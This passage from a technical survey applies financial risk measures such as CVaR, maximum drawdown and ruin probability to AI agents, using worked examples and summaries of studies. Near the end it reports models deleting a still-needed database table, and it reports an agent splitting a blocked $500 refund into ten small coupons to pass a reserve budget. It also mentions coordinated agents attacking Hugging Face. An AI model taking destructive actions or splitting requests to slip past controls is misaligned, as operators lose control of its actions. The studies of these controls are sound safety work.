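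The gap between financial risk and harm is wider for deaths, because a reserve cannot compensate the person who dies. Setting aside more money doesn't make an agent less likely to kill someone. Governments do assign a monetary value to small reductions in the risk of death, for example when they decide whether a road barrier is worth its cost. The same approach could help a hospital compare two triage agents that slightly change the risk for thousands of patients. The chance of a death and the expected number of deaths should still be reported in their own column, with their own limit.

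Translation invariance is also a problem when the harm falls on people who receive none of the benefit. Agent B earns $12 per episode, and subtracting that from its losses lowers its 99% CVaR from $1,000 to $988. This is correct if the operator receives the $12 and bears the loss. Suppose instead that B earns $1,000 per episode and its $100,000 losses fall on strangers. Its 99% CVaR is then $0, although the strangers are in as much danger as before.

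Law invariance also hides who is harmed, because two agents with the same loss distribution get the same score even if one of them always harms the same small group. Calculating separate statistics for outsiders, without deducting the operator's earnings, addresses this problem and also stops those earnings from offsetting harm to outsiders. The operator's own figure may also omit harm that the operator would never pay for, since a bankrupt firm pays only part of what it owes.

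### Averaging severity levels

All these statistics need losses on a numerical scale, but many kinds of harm come only with a ranking. The levels can be numbered and averaged, but the result depends on which numbers are chosen. Suppose two agents, C and D, each run 1,000 episodes, graded on Owiredu-Ashley's seven-level scale. All but ten of each agent's episodes are at L0 (no harm), so each agent's 99% CVaR is the average over those ten.

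| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Ten worst episodes | 10 at L3 | 8 at L2, 2 at L6 |
| Average if L0 to L6 count as 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Average if L0 to L6 count as 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 | 4.0 | 8.0 |

Agent D looks slightly safer than C with the first set of numbers and twice as dangerous with the second. Both sets keep the levels in the right order, and the scale gives no reason to prefer either. The comparison of means over all 1,000 episodes reverses in the same way.

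Unlike CVaR, VaR makes sense on a ranked scale, despite its other weaknesses. The episode at a given position in the ranking stays at the same level whatever numbers we assign to the levels.

Another option is to report the share of episodes at or above each level. If one agent has a lower share at every level, its average is lower under any numbering of the levels that keeps their order. Neither agent C nor agent D has a lower share at every level, because C has more episodes at L3 or above (ten against two) and D has more at L4 or above (two against none). Choosing between them requires a judgement about how much worse L6 is than L3, and a developer should state that judgement openly.

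### Dollar values from an agent's log

Xu and colleagues try to avoid the problem by assigning dollar values directly, using fixed rules that anyone can inspect. A program reads an episode's log and sorts each action into a class, such as reading, messaging or deleting. It then scores the action for irreversibility, blast radius, uncertainty, timing and attribution (how clearly the log ties any harm to the agent).

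Irreversibility multiplies the other four scores. It is 0 for reading a file, 0.8 for sending an external email and 1 for a permanent deletion, so an agent that only reads files scores zero. The program adds 60% of the average action score to 40% of the average score in the worst tail, then converts the result into a probability of loss. The expected loss is this probability times a dollar severity, which depends on the task and the customer's assets.

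In one worked example, an agent repairs code that reads dates and then updates a live database without a trial run. Eight of its ten actions score zero, the code edit scores 0.081 and the database update scores 0.621. The formula gives a 22% chance of a loss, so with $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453.

That result depends on how many actions count as the tail. The example uses only the worst action, but elsewhere the paper sets the tail at the worst 20%, which would be two actions out of ten. Averaging the two worst actions lowers the chance of a loss to about 13% and the expected loss to about $3,800. The update would then have gone ahead, because the example stops an irreversible action only when the estimated chance of a loss is above 15%.

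For the dollar severities, Xu and colleagues collected 31 public loss events, 28 of them with a dollar amount. The amounts run from an $812 award over wrong advice from Air Canada's chatbot to a projected $2.3 billion for the cyberattack on Change Healthcare, a US payments company. Most of the events they name did not involve AI. These include data breaches, ransomware and a trading error that cost Knight Capital $460 million in 2012. Only two events cover finance, and only one covers work on documents.

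Xu and colleagues use the events only to check that their severities are on a plausible scale, not to estimate how often agents cause losses. They warn that the results can be used to rank policies but not to set insurance prices. Expert reviewers accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which supports the classification but not the dollar amounts. The reviewers found the reasoning behind the loss fully convincing in 54% of cases and partly convincing in the rest.

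Even accurate figures would measure insurance claims, which can differ greatly from harm. For a customer with $250,000 of assets, the default contract has a $2,000 deductible and a $200,000 limit. Agent A's $500 losses are below the deductible, so its claimable loss would be zero. Each of agent B's $100,000 losses would count as $98,000, before any discount for weak evidence. That is the right comparison for an insurer, but the customer would still lose $500 in one of every 50 episodes with agent A.

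### A hundred copies of one agent

Subadditivity concerns the total of two losses, so it assumes that harms can be added, which isn't always true. If one agent leaks a list of patient numbers with names and another leaks the same numbers with diagnoses, the two leaks together are far worse than the sum of their separate effects. Majumdar and Pavone similarly question whether the axioms on diversification should apply at all to robots that can't perform two parts of a task separately, such as keeping the torso upright and looking at a target.

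For software agents, the more pressing question is whether running many copies spreads the risk. Suppose an operator runs 100 copies of agent B for one episode each. The copies might fail independently, or they might share one fault, so that either all fail or none do.

| 100 copies, one episode each | Independent failures | Shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total loss | $1,000 | $1,000 |
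| Chance of any loss | 0.995% | 0.01% |
| CVaR at 99% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| CVaR at 99.99% | about $149,000 | $10 million |

At the 99% level, the two cases have the same CVaR, because losses in both occur less than 1% of the time and CVaR then depends only on the mean. At 99.99%, the shared fault's CVaR is 67 times as high. An operator who chose the 99% level would have no warning that a single fault could cost $10 million.

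Subadditivity holds in both cases. One copy has a 99.99% CVaR of $100,000, so the sum for 100 copies is $10 million. That is exactly right if the copies share a fault and far too high if they are independent. The axiom is useful in practice because the sum is a safe upper limit when nobody knows how the failures are related. Adding the VaRs of individual copies provides no such limit, as we saw in the example with three copies of agent A.

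Real copies probably fall somewhere in between, and even a small proportion of shared failures can raise the tail risk substantially. If 1% of each copy's failures came from a common fault and the rest were independent, the 99.99% CVaR of the 100 copies would rise from $149,000 to about $247,000.

Nagaraj and Lee prove what happens as the number of copies grows. Suppose a common fault occurs with probability p and costs M per agent, and each agent also has independent losses that average μ. If p is no greater than 1 − β, the CVaR of the average loss per agent approaches

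M × p/(1 − β) + μ.

As copies are added, the average loss per copy from independent failures approaches its expected value, but the tail loss per copy from a shared fault does not fall. The 99.99% CVaR for agent B stays at $100,000 per copy if all failures are shared, and eventually falls to $10 if they are all independent. With more copies, the difference also appears at lower tail levels. With 10,000 copies, the 99% CVaR of the total loss is about $440,000 if failures are independent and $10 million if they are shared.

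In a simulation of 256 agents, Nagaraj and Lee found that the reserve needed at the 99% level was $153 per agent when agents failed independently and $782 when they shared a model. A single agent needed $2,245, so sharing a model removed much of the benefit of diversification but not all of it, although Nagaraj and Lee write that agents on a shared model get no such benefit.

Xu and colleagues reach a similar result for insurers. If a faulty model update can hit every customer at once, the average claim stays uncertain no matter how many customers the insurer has. For such losses, they recommend reinsurance, public support or limits on cover.

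Using different models may not lower the floor enough when agents influence one another. Nagaraj and Lee show that if each agent passes on a fraction λ of its peers' average harm, the floor rises by a factor of 1/(1 − λ), so it doubles when λ is one half. They also prove that agents with entirely different models can have a common floor if they follow one another more closely under stress. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had been exchanging messages on a shared board, which they could still have done if each had run a different model.

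## Maximum drawdown

CVaR measures how bad an agent's worst episodes are, but not whether they come close together. Ten $500 losses spread over a year may be a nuisance, while the same ten in one afternoon could empty an account. Maximum drawdown captures this difference because it is calculated from a running balance.

A drawdown is the gap between a balance and its highest earlier value. If V_t is the balance at time t,

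D_t = (highest balance up to time t) − V_t,

and the maximum drawdown is the largest D_t in the period. The percentage version divides D_t by the highest balance so far. Suppose an agent manages an account with these weekly balances:

| Week | Balance | Highest so far | Drawdown | Percentage drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 | 0% |
| 2 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 | 0% |
| 3 | $9,000 | $12,000 | $3,000 | 25% |
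| 4 | $11,000 | $12,000 | $1,000 | 8.3% |
| 5 | $15,000 | $15,000 | $0 | 0% |
| 6 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $0 | 0% |
| 7 | $16,000 | $20,000 | $4,000 | 20% |
| 8 | $18,000 | $20,000 | $2,000 | 10% |
| 9 | $21,000 | $21,000 | $0 | 0% |
| 10 | $22,000 | $22,000 | $0 | 0% |

The maximum drawdown in dollars is $4,000, in week 7, while the maximum in percentage terms is 25%, in week 3. *A Drawdown Formula for Stock Trading Via Linear Feedback*, by Malekpour and Barmish, gives a starker example, in which the largest percentage fall is from 0.2 to 0.05 and the largest absolute fall is a later one from 10 to 5.

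The percentage version also depends on how much money is in the account. If the owner had deposited another $90,000 at the start, every drawdown in dollars would be the same, but the largest percentage would drop to 3.6%. Hsieh (2026) points out in *On Control of Drawdown* that a percentage drawdown stays at or below 100% only if the balance never goes negative. An agent that starts from zero, earns $36,000 and then loses $100,000 has a drawdown of 278%. Dollars are therefore the better unit unless the agent has a definite sum of money behind it.

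Fund managers care about drawdowns because a deep one can end their business. *Portfolio Optimization with Drawdown Constraints* (Chekhlov, Uryasev and Zabarankin, 2003) reports that a bank typically reviews a trader whose account has fallen by about 15% of its backing capital and may shut the trader down at about 20%. *Drawdown* (Goldberg and Mahmoud, 2014) adds that investors who trade with borrowed money may have to sell at the bottom and miss the recovery.

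### Why the order of losses matters

Agent A earns $12 per episode and loses $500 in 2% of episodes, so a bad episode costs it $488 net. Suppose it has five bad episodes out of 250. If they are 50 episodes apart, it earns back each loss before the next one, and its maximum drawdown is $488. If they are consecutive, its maximum drawdown is $2,440. The CVaR per episode is the same in both cases.

A faulty update could cause a run of losses that lasts until someone notices it. CVaR calculated on weekly totals can capture part of this effect, but it doesn't depend on the order of the weeks. For US shares and bonds, Goldberg and Mahmoud fitted a model in which each return depends partly on the previous one. The strength of that dependence correlated much more closely with their drawdown measure than with CVaR or volatility.

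Maximum drawdown is not a coherent risk measure. Adding $1,000 to a reserve lowers the CVaR of the remaining loss by $1,000 but leaves the drawdown unchanged. Drawdown also violates monotonicity. An account that rises from $0 to $10,000 and then falls to $5,000 has a drawdown of $5,000, while one that stays at $0 has none, even though the first account's balance is never lower.

### Averaging the worst drawdowns

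Maximum drawdown depends on a single event, so Chekhlov and colleagues proposed conditional drawdown-at-risk (CDaR), which averages the worst drawdowns along one path. At a level of 80%, the CDaR of the ten-week account is the average of its two largest weekly drawdowns, or $3,500. At 0%, it is the average of all ten, or $1,000, and as the level approaches 100%, it becomes the maximum drawdown. A longer drawdown counts for more because it covers more of the weeks in the average.

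This version of CDaR applies to a single history, and Chekhlov and colleagues left measures over many possible histories to later work. *Capital Asset Pricing Model (CAPM) with drawdown measure* covers both single and multiple histories.

Goldberg and Mahmoud's conditional expected drawdown (CED) uses many histories of the same length. It takes the maximum drawdown of each and averages the worst of these maxima:

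CED_α = 1/(1 − α) × the integral of DT_u from u = α to u = 1,

where DT_u is the u-quantile of the maximum drawdown. A 95% CED is therefore the average maximum drawdown in the worst 5% of histories. It has the same form as CVaR, with a maximum drawdown in place of a loss. An operator with only one history has to simulate the others or cut the record into shorter periods.

### Agents A and B over 10,000 episodes

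For agent A, a standard approximation gives the expected maximum drawdown without a simulation. It replaces the balance with a Brownian motion, a continuous random path with an average gain of μ and a standard deviation of σ per episode. *On the Maximum Drawdown of a Brownian Motion* (2004), by Magdon-Ismail and colleagues, derives the expected maximum drawdown over T episodes. When μ is positive, it is

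(2σ²/μ) × Q(μ²T/2σ²).

Q has no simple formula, but Wuertz includes a table of its values in software for the statistical language R. Agent A gains $2 per episode on average, with a variance of 500² × 0.02 × 0.98 = 4,900, so σ is $70. Over 10,000 episodes, μ²T/2σ² is 4.08, and Q is about 0.88. The expected maximum drawdown is therefore 4,900 × 0.88, or about $4,300.

*Limiting Distribution of the Maximum Drawdown for Brownian Motion with Positive Drift* (Bermin and Holm, 2025) proves that over long periods the maximum drawdown approaches a Gumbel distribution, a standard distribution for the largest of many random values. As a check, the paper's formula gives an average maximum drawdown of about $4,100 for agent A, with half of all runs below about $3,900 and one in ten above about $6,200. The Brownian approximation works reasonably well for A because each $500 loss is small compared with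 a typical maximum drawdown.

The formula works badly for agent B, which loses $100,000 in 0.01% of episodes and earns $12 per episode. It gives an expected maximum drawdown of about $117,000 over 10,000 episodes, but the correct value is about $88,000. B has a 37% chance of no losses, in which case its balance only rises and its drawdown is zero. It has a 37% chance of exactly one loss, for a drawdown of about $100,000, and a 26% chance of two or more. Earning back one loss takes over 8,300 episodes, so a second loss usually comes before the balance has recovered and makes the drawdown larger.

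| Over 10,000 episodes | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected profit | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Chance of no drawdown | Almost zero | 37% |
| Expected maximum drawdown | About $4,300 | About $88,000 |
| 95% CED | About $8,300 | About $295,000 |

A developer who ran each agent once for 10,000 episodes would therefore have a 37% chance of concluding that B has no drawdown risk. The agents' drawdown distributions differ clearly, but comparing a single observed drawdown from each may rank them in the wrong order.

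The 95% CED also separates the agents much better than the 95% CVaR per episode, which is $200 for both. Much of that improvement comes from measuring 10,000 episodes together instead of one at a time. The 95% CVaR of total losses over 10,000 episodes, before earnings, also separates the agents, at about $115,000 for A and $347,000 for B.

### Where people use it for AI agents

The known uses of maximum drawdown for AI agents are in trading. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviews 185 studies of trading agents and related tools, and lists drawdown controls among the agents' risk functions. Maximum drawdown does not appear to have an established use for agents that write code, manage databases or deal with customers.

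*STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models in a replay of 82 trading days from March to June 2025. Each model had $100,000 to trade 20 large US stocks and ran three times. Average maximum drawdowns ranged from 11.2% to 14.9%, compared with 15.2% for buying equal amounts of all 20 stocks and holding them. Chen and colleagues conclude that the agents can manage downside risk, but an agent that kept some of its money in cash would also have had a smaller drawdown.

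*When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) followed four agent designs, each with five models, as they traded two stocks and two cryptocurrencies in live markets in August and September 2025. On Tesla stock, maximum drawdowns with GPT-4.1 ranged from 4.4% for InvestorAgent to 38.7% for TradeAgent, compared with 6.3% for holding the stock. The paper concludes that the design matters more than the model. InvestorAgent's Tesla results fit that conclusion, since its drawdown varied only from 4.4% to 8.5% across models. TradeAgent's results fit it less well, because its drawdown varied from 5.7% to 38.7%.

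One agent in that test had a drawdown of 0% on bitcoin. Its return and volatility were also zero, so it probably never held a position. Like an attack-success rate of zero, a drawdown of zero can come from an agent that does nothing.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested directly how much of a lower drawdown comes from investing less. The benchmark, published in November 2026, replays three periods in the US stock market: the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rise of 2026. In one experiment, Wang added different rules to the prompt of an agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna and compared each version with the original in six pairs of runs. The average changes, in percentage points, were:

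| Rule in the prompt | Share of money in stocks | Maximum drawdown | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold 30% cash when the market looks uncertain or risky | −30.3 | −9.4 | −5.6 |
| Always hold 30% cash | −36.7 | −12.7 | −4.2 |
| Always hold 50% cash | −49.6 | −18.4 | +0.1 |
| Sell any stock that falls 8% below its purchase price | −10.4 | −5.0 | −4.9 |

The cash rules reduced drawdown mainly by having the agent hold less in stocks. Maximum drawdown fell by three to four points for every 10 points less in stocks, and none of the rules improved the agent's choice of stocks. The stop-loss in the last row might have had no effect on drawdown, since the 95% interval for its effect included zero.

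None of the changes in return was statistically significant, but with only six pairs the intervals were wide. For the 50% cash rule, the interval ran from a loss of 19.5 points to a gain of 16.8. The rule's average effect was small, but its effects in individual markets were large and went in opposite directions. It raised the return by 24.3 points in 2022 and lowered it by 24.8 points in 2020, when the agent missed much of the rebound.

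Across Wang's blind runs, which hid company names and dates from the agents, the agents also chose bad times to cut their exposure. They had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak in February 2020, 14% at the bottom in March and only 42% at the end of June. Selling during a crash can limit the drawdown while locking in much of the loss.

Small differences in drawdown are also weak evidence about which model is better. In Wang's benchmark, two runs that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 points of return apart on average. Wang did not report this comparison for drawdown, but Chen and colleagues ran each model only three times, and their models' drawdowns fell within a 3.7-point range. That range is too narrow to support a detailed ranking.

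Some benchmarks report maximum drawdown alongside records of the agent's decisions. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (Xue, 2026) describes TradeArena, which also counts the trades that a separate risk control blocked or reduced. An agent that keeps proposing reckless trades can have a small drawdown if the control stops them, so its balance alone would not reveal the problem.

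### Harm that only accumulates

The main objection to using maximum drawdown for safety is that many harms, such as data leaks and deaths, cannot be reversed. If a running total of harm can only rise, it is always worst at the end of the period, so the maximum drawdown equals the total harm. The 95% CED then equals the 95% CVaR of total harm, so neither drawdown measure adds any information.

The same effect appears in some of the trading results. TradeAgent with GPT-4.1 lost 38.72% on Tesla, and its maximum drawdown was also 38.72%, because its balance never rose above its starting value and ended at its lowest point.

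Maximum drawdown also grows with the length of the record. The Brownian formula gives very different rates of growth depending on whether an agent makes or loses money on average. If agent A's losses stayed the same but its earnings changed, its expected maximum drawdown would be:

| Earnings per episode | Average profit | 10,000 episodes | 1 million episodes | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
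| $12 | $2 | $4,300 | $9,800 | Logarithmic |
| $10 | $0 | $8,800 | $88,000 | Square root |
| $8 | −$2 | $22,400 | $2 million | Linear |

An agent with a long record will tend to have a larger maximum drawdown than an identical agent with a short one. Dividing by the number of episodes does not solve this, because it can make the agent with the longer record look better. With earnings of $12, agent A's expected maximum drawdown is 43 cents per episode over 10,000 episodes but about 1 cent over 1 million. A fair comparison needs periods of equal length and exposure, such as the six-month periods that Goldberg and Mahmoud used for the US stock market.

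Measured drawdown also depends on how often the balance is recorded. Goldberg and Mahmoud note that daily prices do not show the "flash crash" at all, because US shares plunged and rebounded within a day. An operator who checks an agent's balance once a week could miss a large loss that the agent earned back before the next check.

In the table, Agent A does the same harm in all three rows, but its drawdown is much smaller when it earns more. As with CVaR, netting gains against losses can hide harm to outsiders. If an agent earns its operator $600 a week and costs strangers $500 a week, the combined balance rises every week and the maximum drawdown is zero, although the strangers lose $26,000 a year. A separate account for the strangers can only fall unless someone compensates them, so its maximum drawdown is again just their total loss.

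### Damage that can be repaired

Maximum drawdown works best for quantities that can fall and recover. A backlog of unrepaired damage is a particularly good example because it is itself a drawdown. Suppose an agent corrupts customer records and staff can repair 12 a day. Each day, the backlog rises by the number of newly corrupted records and falls by up to 12, but it can't go below zero. The backlog therefore equals the drawdown of a balance that gains 12 each day and loses one for each corrupted record.

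Suppose staff can repair 12 corrupted records a day. If the agent corrupts 10 records every day, staff repair them all and no backlog builds up. If it corrupts 100 records in one day and none for the next nine, the backlog reaches 88 and takes eight more days to clear. If two such bursts come on consecutive days, the backlog reaches 176 and takes another 15 days to clear. All three patterns can produce 200 corrupted records in 20 days, so the operator needs the maximum backlog as well as the total to see how far behind the repairs could get.

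Netting repairs against damage is appropriate here because a repair fixes an actual record. Idle time before a burst doesn't offset later damage, since the backlog can't go below zero. Any harm before the repair, such as a loan refused because of a corrupted record, still has to be counted separately.

Service availability can also recover, but its maximum drawdown doesn't measure how long recovery takes. An outage of the whole service is a 100% drawdown whether it lasts one minute or, like the PocketOS outage, 30 hours. The 95% CDaR does depend on duration, because it averages drawdown over the worst 5% of the time, which is 36 hours in a 30-day month. A 30-hour outage gives a 95% CDaR of 83%, while a one-minute outage gives about 0.05%.

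An operator can use a limit on an account's drawdown to restrict what an agent may do. Hsieh proves that a trading strategy is certain to stay within a drawdown limit only if no trade can lose more than the current balance minus the lowest balance the limit allows. If the limit is 20% and the account's peak was $100,000, the balance must not fall below $80,000, so at a balance of $90,000 the next trade may risk at most $10,000.

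The same rule could apply to an agent that makes payments. Under a 20% limit, agent B would need about $500,000 in its account to run even one episode, because an episode could lose $100,000. The guarantee fails if an episode can lose more than the assumed maximum.

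## Ruin probability

Ruin probability is the chance that losses exhaust the reserve, either by a given date or ever. Actuaries use it to judge whether an insurer will stay solvent. Maximum drawdown measures how far a balance falls, but not whether its owner can afford the loss.

The standard model takes its name from the Swedish mathematicians Harald Cramér and Filip Lundberg. An insurer starts with a reserve u, earns income at a steady rate c and pays losses that arrive at random. Its balance at time t is

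U(t) = u + ct − (X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N),

where N is the number of losses so far and each X is the size of one loss. The losses arrive at a constant average rate λ, independently of one another, and their sizes are independent draws from one distribution. For an agent, t counts episodes, c is the earnings per episode and λ is the chance of a loss per episode.

The time of ruin, τ, is the first time the balance reaches zero or less. *Building Resilience in Wireless Communication Systems With a Secret-Key Budget* (Besser, Schaefer and Poor, 2024) distinguishes the chance of ruin by time t, P(τ ≤ t), from the chance of ultimate ruin, P(τ < ∞). The balance in that paper is a stock of encryption keys, which a radio link generates when idle and uses up when it sends messages, so ruin probability can also apply to reserves other than money.

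Eventual ruin is certain, whatever the size of the reserve, unless average income exceeds average losses (*Multivariate Subexponential Distributions and Their Applications*, 2015). Actuaries call this requirement the net profit condition. Agents A and B both meet it, since each earns $12 per episode and loses $10 on average.

### Lundberg's bound

When very large losses are rare enough, there is a positive number R that solves

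λ × (E[e^(RX)] − 1) = cR,

and Lundberg's bound states that the chance of ultimate ruin is at most e^(−Ru).

This value of R keeps the average of e^(−R × balance) constant over time. The quantity starts at e^(−Ru) and is at least 1 at ruin, because the balance is then zero or negative. If ruin were more likely than e^(−Ru), those cases alone would push the average above its starting value.

R is the exponent per dollar of reserve, so each extra dollar multiplies the bound on the chance of ruin by the same factor. Doubling the reserve therefore squares the bound. If a reserve limits the chance of ruin to 1%, twice the reserve limits it to 0.01%.

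### Agents A and B with a $50,000 reserve

Agent A loses $500 in 2% of episodes, so its equation is 0.02 × (e^(500R) − 1) = 12R. The solution is R ≈ 0.0007 per dollar. With a $50,000 reserve, the bound is e^(−35.4), which is less than one in 10^15.

Agent B loses $100,000 in 0.01% of episodes. Its losses are 200 times larger than A's, so its exponent is 200 times smaller, and the bound on its ruin probability is 84%, which is too high to be reassuring. After n episodes without a loss, B's balance is $50,000 + $12n, which stays below $100,000 for the first 4,166 episodes. There is a 34% chance that the first incident occurs in that time and exhausts the reserve.

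B could still be ruined after surviving those episodes. For example, a first loss in episode 5,000 would leave only $10,000, and a second could easily follow before the balance recovered.

| Chance of ruin | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1,000 episodes | Below 1 in 10^15 | 9.5% |
| Within 4,166 episodes | Below 1 in 10^15 | 34% |
| Within 10,000 episodes | Below 1 in 10^15 | 42% |
| Ever | Below 1 in 10^15 | 75% |

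The agents have the same expected loss and expected profit, but an operator with $50,000 could run A indefinitely and should not run B at all. With $5 million, however, B's chance of ruin would be at most about one in 50 million. By Lundberg's bound, a reserve of about $6,500 for A or $1.3 million for B is enough to keep the chance of ultimate ruin below 1%.

A's tiny probability of ruin depends on the model being right. If A's earnings fell from $12 to $10.10 per episode, the bound would rise to 14%, and at $10 eventual ruin would be certain. The assumption that episodes are independent matters even more. A faulty update that made A lose $500 in every episode would empty the reserve in 103 episodes. If the chance of such an update occurring and going unnoticed for that long were one in 10,000, A's real chance of ruin would also be about one in 10,000, far above the model's bound.

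### Ruin by a single loss

Lundberg's bound fails when losses have a heavy tail. The average of e^(RX) is then infinite for every positive R, so the equation for R has no positive solution.

A different result applies, which *Ruin Probabilities for Risk Process in a Regime Switching Environment* (2021) credits to Pakes (1975) and to Embrechts and Veraverbeke (1982). It covers subexponential losses. For these, the chance that the sum of n losses exceeds a very large amount is about n times the chance that one loss does (the definition in *A note on Veraverbeke's theorem* (2014)). In other words, when the total is enormous, one loss usually accounts for nearly all of it. The theorem strictly needs this property for a related distribution, the integrated tail, but the common heavy-tailed models satisfy both conditions. If μ is the average loss, then for a large reserve

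chance of ultimate ruin ≈ λ/(c − λμ) × the integral of P(X > x) from x = u to infinity.

Suppose a version of agent A has the same earnings, still has a loss in 2% of episodes, and still loses $500 on average when it does, but its losses now follow a power law with a tail index of 2. The smallest loss is $250, and the chance that a loss exceeds x is (250/x)². With a $50,000 reserve, the formula gives a 1.25% chance of ruin, compared with less than one in 10^15 for the original.

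Extra reserves also reduce the risk far less. Doubling the reserve to $100,000 only halves the chance of ruin, to about 0.6%. Lowering that chance to one in a million would take a reserve of $625 million, whereas the original agent A would need about $20,000.

*A new class of large claim size distributions* (Beck, Blath and Scheutzow, 2013) proves part of the same result for a wider class of losses, also based on the principle of one big jump. Ruin by a single loss is therefore not specific to power-law losses.

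*Exact solution of the ruin problem in the Cramér–Lundberg with proportional investments* (2026) studies an insurer that also invests in a risky asset, and concludes that ruin matters for solvency in its model only when one claim is a material fraction of the reserve. Operators can therefore do a quick check before any calculation by comparing the size of one loss with the reserve. One loss is 1% of the reserve for Agent A and 200% for Agent B, even though B's losses never exceed $100,000 and so do not have a heavy tail.

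### Insuring an agent's work

Operators could pass the risk of ruin to an insurer, which would then need its own reserve. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for paying agents and compensating their users. The user's fee goes into escrow, and the agent's provider receives it only after an evaluator has checked the work.

Escrow isn't enough when the agent has to handle the user's money before anyone can check the result. For these jobs, the user can buy insurance from an underwriter, who sets a premium and may require the provider to post collateral. In one example, a user who wants to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars pays a premium of 20 cents, and the provider posts $1. After a covered failure, the provider forfeits the collateral and the underwriter pays the rest. If the provider refuses to post collateral, the user can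 cancel or go ahead uninsured.

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%, in which each failure lost all the money involved. The underwriter knew each job's true risk and charged a premium equal to the expected payout plus a margin. With no margin, 45% of users bought cover and average user losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter finished with a balance of −1,412. A 10% margin raised the final balance to 3,419, and a 60% margin produced the highest balance, 9,431. At a 100% margin, only 13% of users bought cover and average losses fell by only 24%.

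Hua and colleagues conclude that an underwriter needs a margin to survive. Ruin theory supports this conclusion, because premiums without a margin fail the net profit condition. The simulation is weaker evidence. With no margin and perfect knowledge of the risks, the underwriter's expected profit is zero, so the deficit of 1,412 came from bad luck in a single run, and another run could have ended with a surplus. The final balance also doesn't show any earlier ruin from which the underwriter later recovered.

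The 61% leaves out the premiums that users paid. Without a margin, premiums equal the underwriter's payouts on average, so users as a group pay for what they recover from the underwriter. Their net gain comes from the providers' collateral and from the risky jobs that the collateral requirement stops. The requirement prevented roughly 12% to 23% of failures, whatever the margin.

In another test, the underwriter underestimated the risks. Its cheap cover attracted more users and cut their losses by up to 91%, but the underwriter's final balance fell as low as −67,483. The simulation lets an insolvent underwriter keep paying claims, whereas a real one would stop, leaving users without the cover they had paid for.

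The Lundberg bound would not help this underwriter choose its reserve, because the amounts at stake follow a lognormal distribution. That distribution is subexponential, so one very large job could cause most of the losses.

### A reserve budget for actions

An agent can also have a budget that shrinks as it takes risky actions. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) tests a version of the toll scheme for agent actions, keeping its fixed budget and safe defaults. Reading data, adding records and making small payments don't reduce the budget. Riskier actions, such as deleting a table or issuing a large refund, each reduce it by the full amount of a conservative reserve, even if the action causes no loss.

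Chen's guarantee divides a total allowance for error, α, among the agent's actions. Each action s gets a share α_s, and its reserve must cover its loss with probability at least 1 − α_s. If the shares add up to no more than α, the probability that losses exceed the budget is at most α, which bounds the probability of ruin by a given date. Unlike the Cramér–Lundberg model, the guarantee does not require independent losses or any income. When the budget runs out, the agent can no longer take risky actions.

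The guarantee limits how often losses exceed the reserves, but not by how much. Suppose α is 5%, spread evenly over 500 actions, so each action's share is 0.01%. An action with agent B's losses meets the condition with a reserve of $0, because it loses nothing 99.99% of the time. Value-at-risk has the same limitation. Chen's reserves include a separate estimate of the action's risk, so they would probably be higher in practice, but the guarantee doesn't require that estimate.

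Chen compared four settings by the budget at which the system allowed half of the agent's requested authority, with riskier actions counting for more. This budget ranged from 289 units for customer refunds to 6,457 for a database. Chen attributes the order of the settings to how hard their worst actions are to reverse. That is plausible, but the gap also reflects the reserves the test required for each action, such as about 6,400 units for deleting one table.

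In a live test, three models cleaned up a database containing a table that looked unused but was still needed. With a budget of 500, no model could delete the table, because the deletion required far more than that. With a budget of 6,500, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 mini each deleted it in all five runs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in two of five. The budget limits how much harm an agent can do but doesn't improve its judgement, so an operator who can afford a larger budget can still let the agent make the mistake.

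Chen also looked for ways around the budget. With a budget of 500, the system blocked a $500 refund because it needed a reserve of 675. Ten $50 coupons all went through because each was small enough to need no reserve. When the system instead calculated one reserve for all ten coupons before the agent could issue any, it blocked them, because together they also needed 675.

### Algorithms that avoid ruin

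Other researchers build the risk of ruin into how an algorithm makes choices. In a bandit problem, an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options whose payoffs it has to learn by trying them. Veroutis and Godin (2024), in *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods*, give the algorithm a starting budget and end the run if the budget reaches zero. Their algorithm aims to maximise

expected gain − w × chance of ruin by the end,

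where w sets how strongly it avoids ruin. Before each choice, it simulates 100 possible futures for every option by resampling the payoffs it has seen so far. It also gives a bonus to options it has rarely tried.

Veroutis and Godin ran each version 1,000 times with eight options and 500 steps. A standard algorithm that ignored ruin survived in 19.5% of runs, while a version with a very high w survived in 74.6%. The average final budget also rose, from 0.81 to 1.74. Even with w at zero, survival improved to 34.6%, because ruin ended all further earnings in the simulated futures. The best average budget, 1.84, came with a w of 100. Raising w to 1,000 slightly increased survival but slightly reduced the average budget.

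The payoffs in these tests followed normal distributions, so a few tries gave a fair idea of an option's risk. The method would fail on an option like agent B. Until the first $100,000 loss, every observed payoff would be $12. Resampling those payoffs could never produce a loss, so the algorithm would treat the option as riskless and keep choosing it.

### Whose ruin, and where the barrier lies

Calculating a ruin probability requires choosing whose reserve to measure. Agent B might ruin its operator, a customer whose money it handles, or neither, if a large insurer covers their losses. A customer with $20,000 in savings could lose everything in an incident that hardly affects the operator, so the operator's ruin probability does not measure the customer's risk.

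The analyst also has to choose the barrier. A firm may have to close before its balance reaches zero, for instance because it can't pay its staff. If agent B's operator has to stop at $20,000, only $30,000 of its reserve is usable, and the chance that the first incident ruins it rises from 34% to 44%. Access to credit would lower the barrier.

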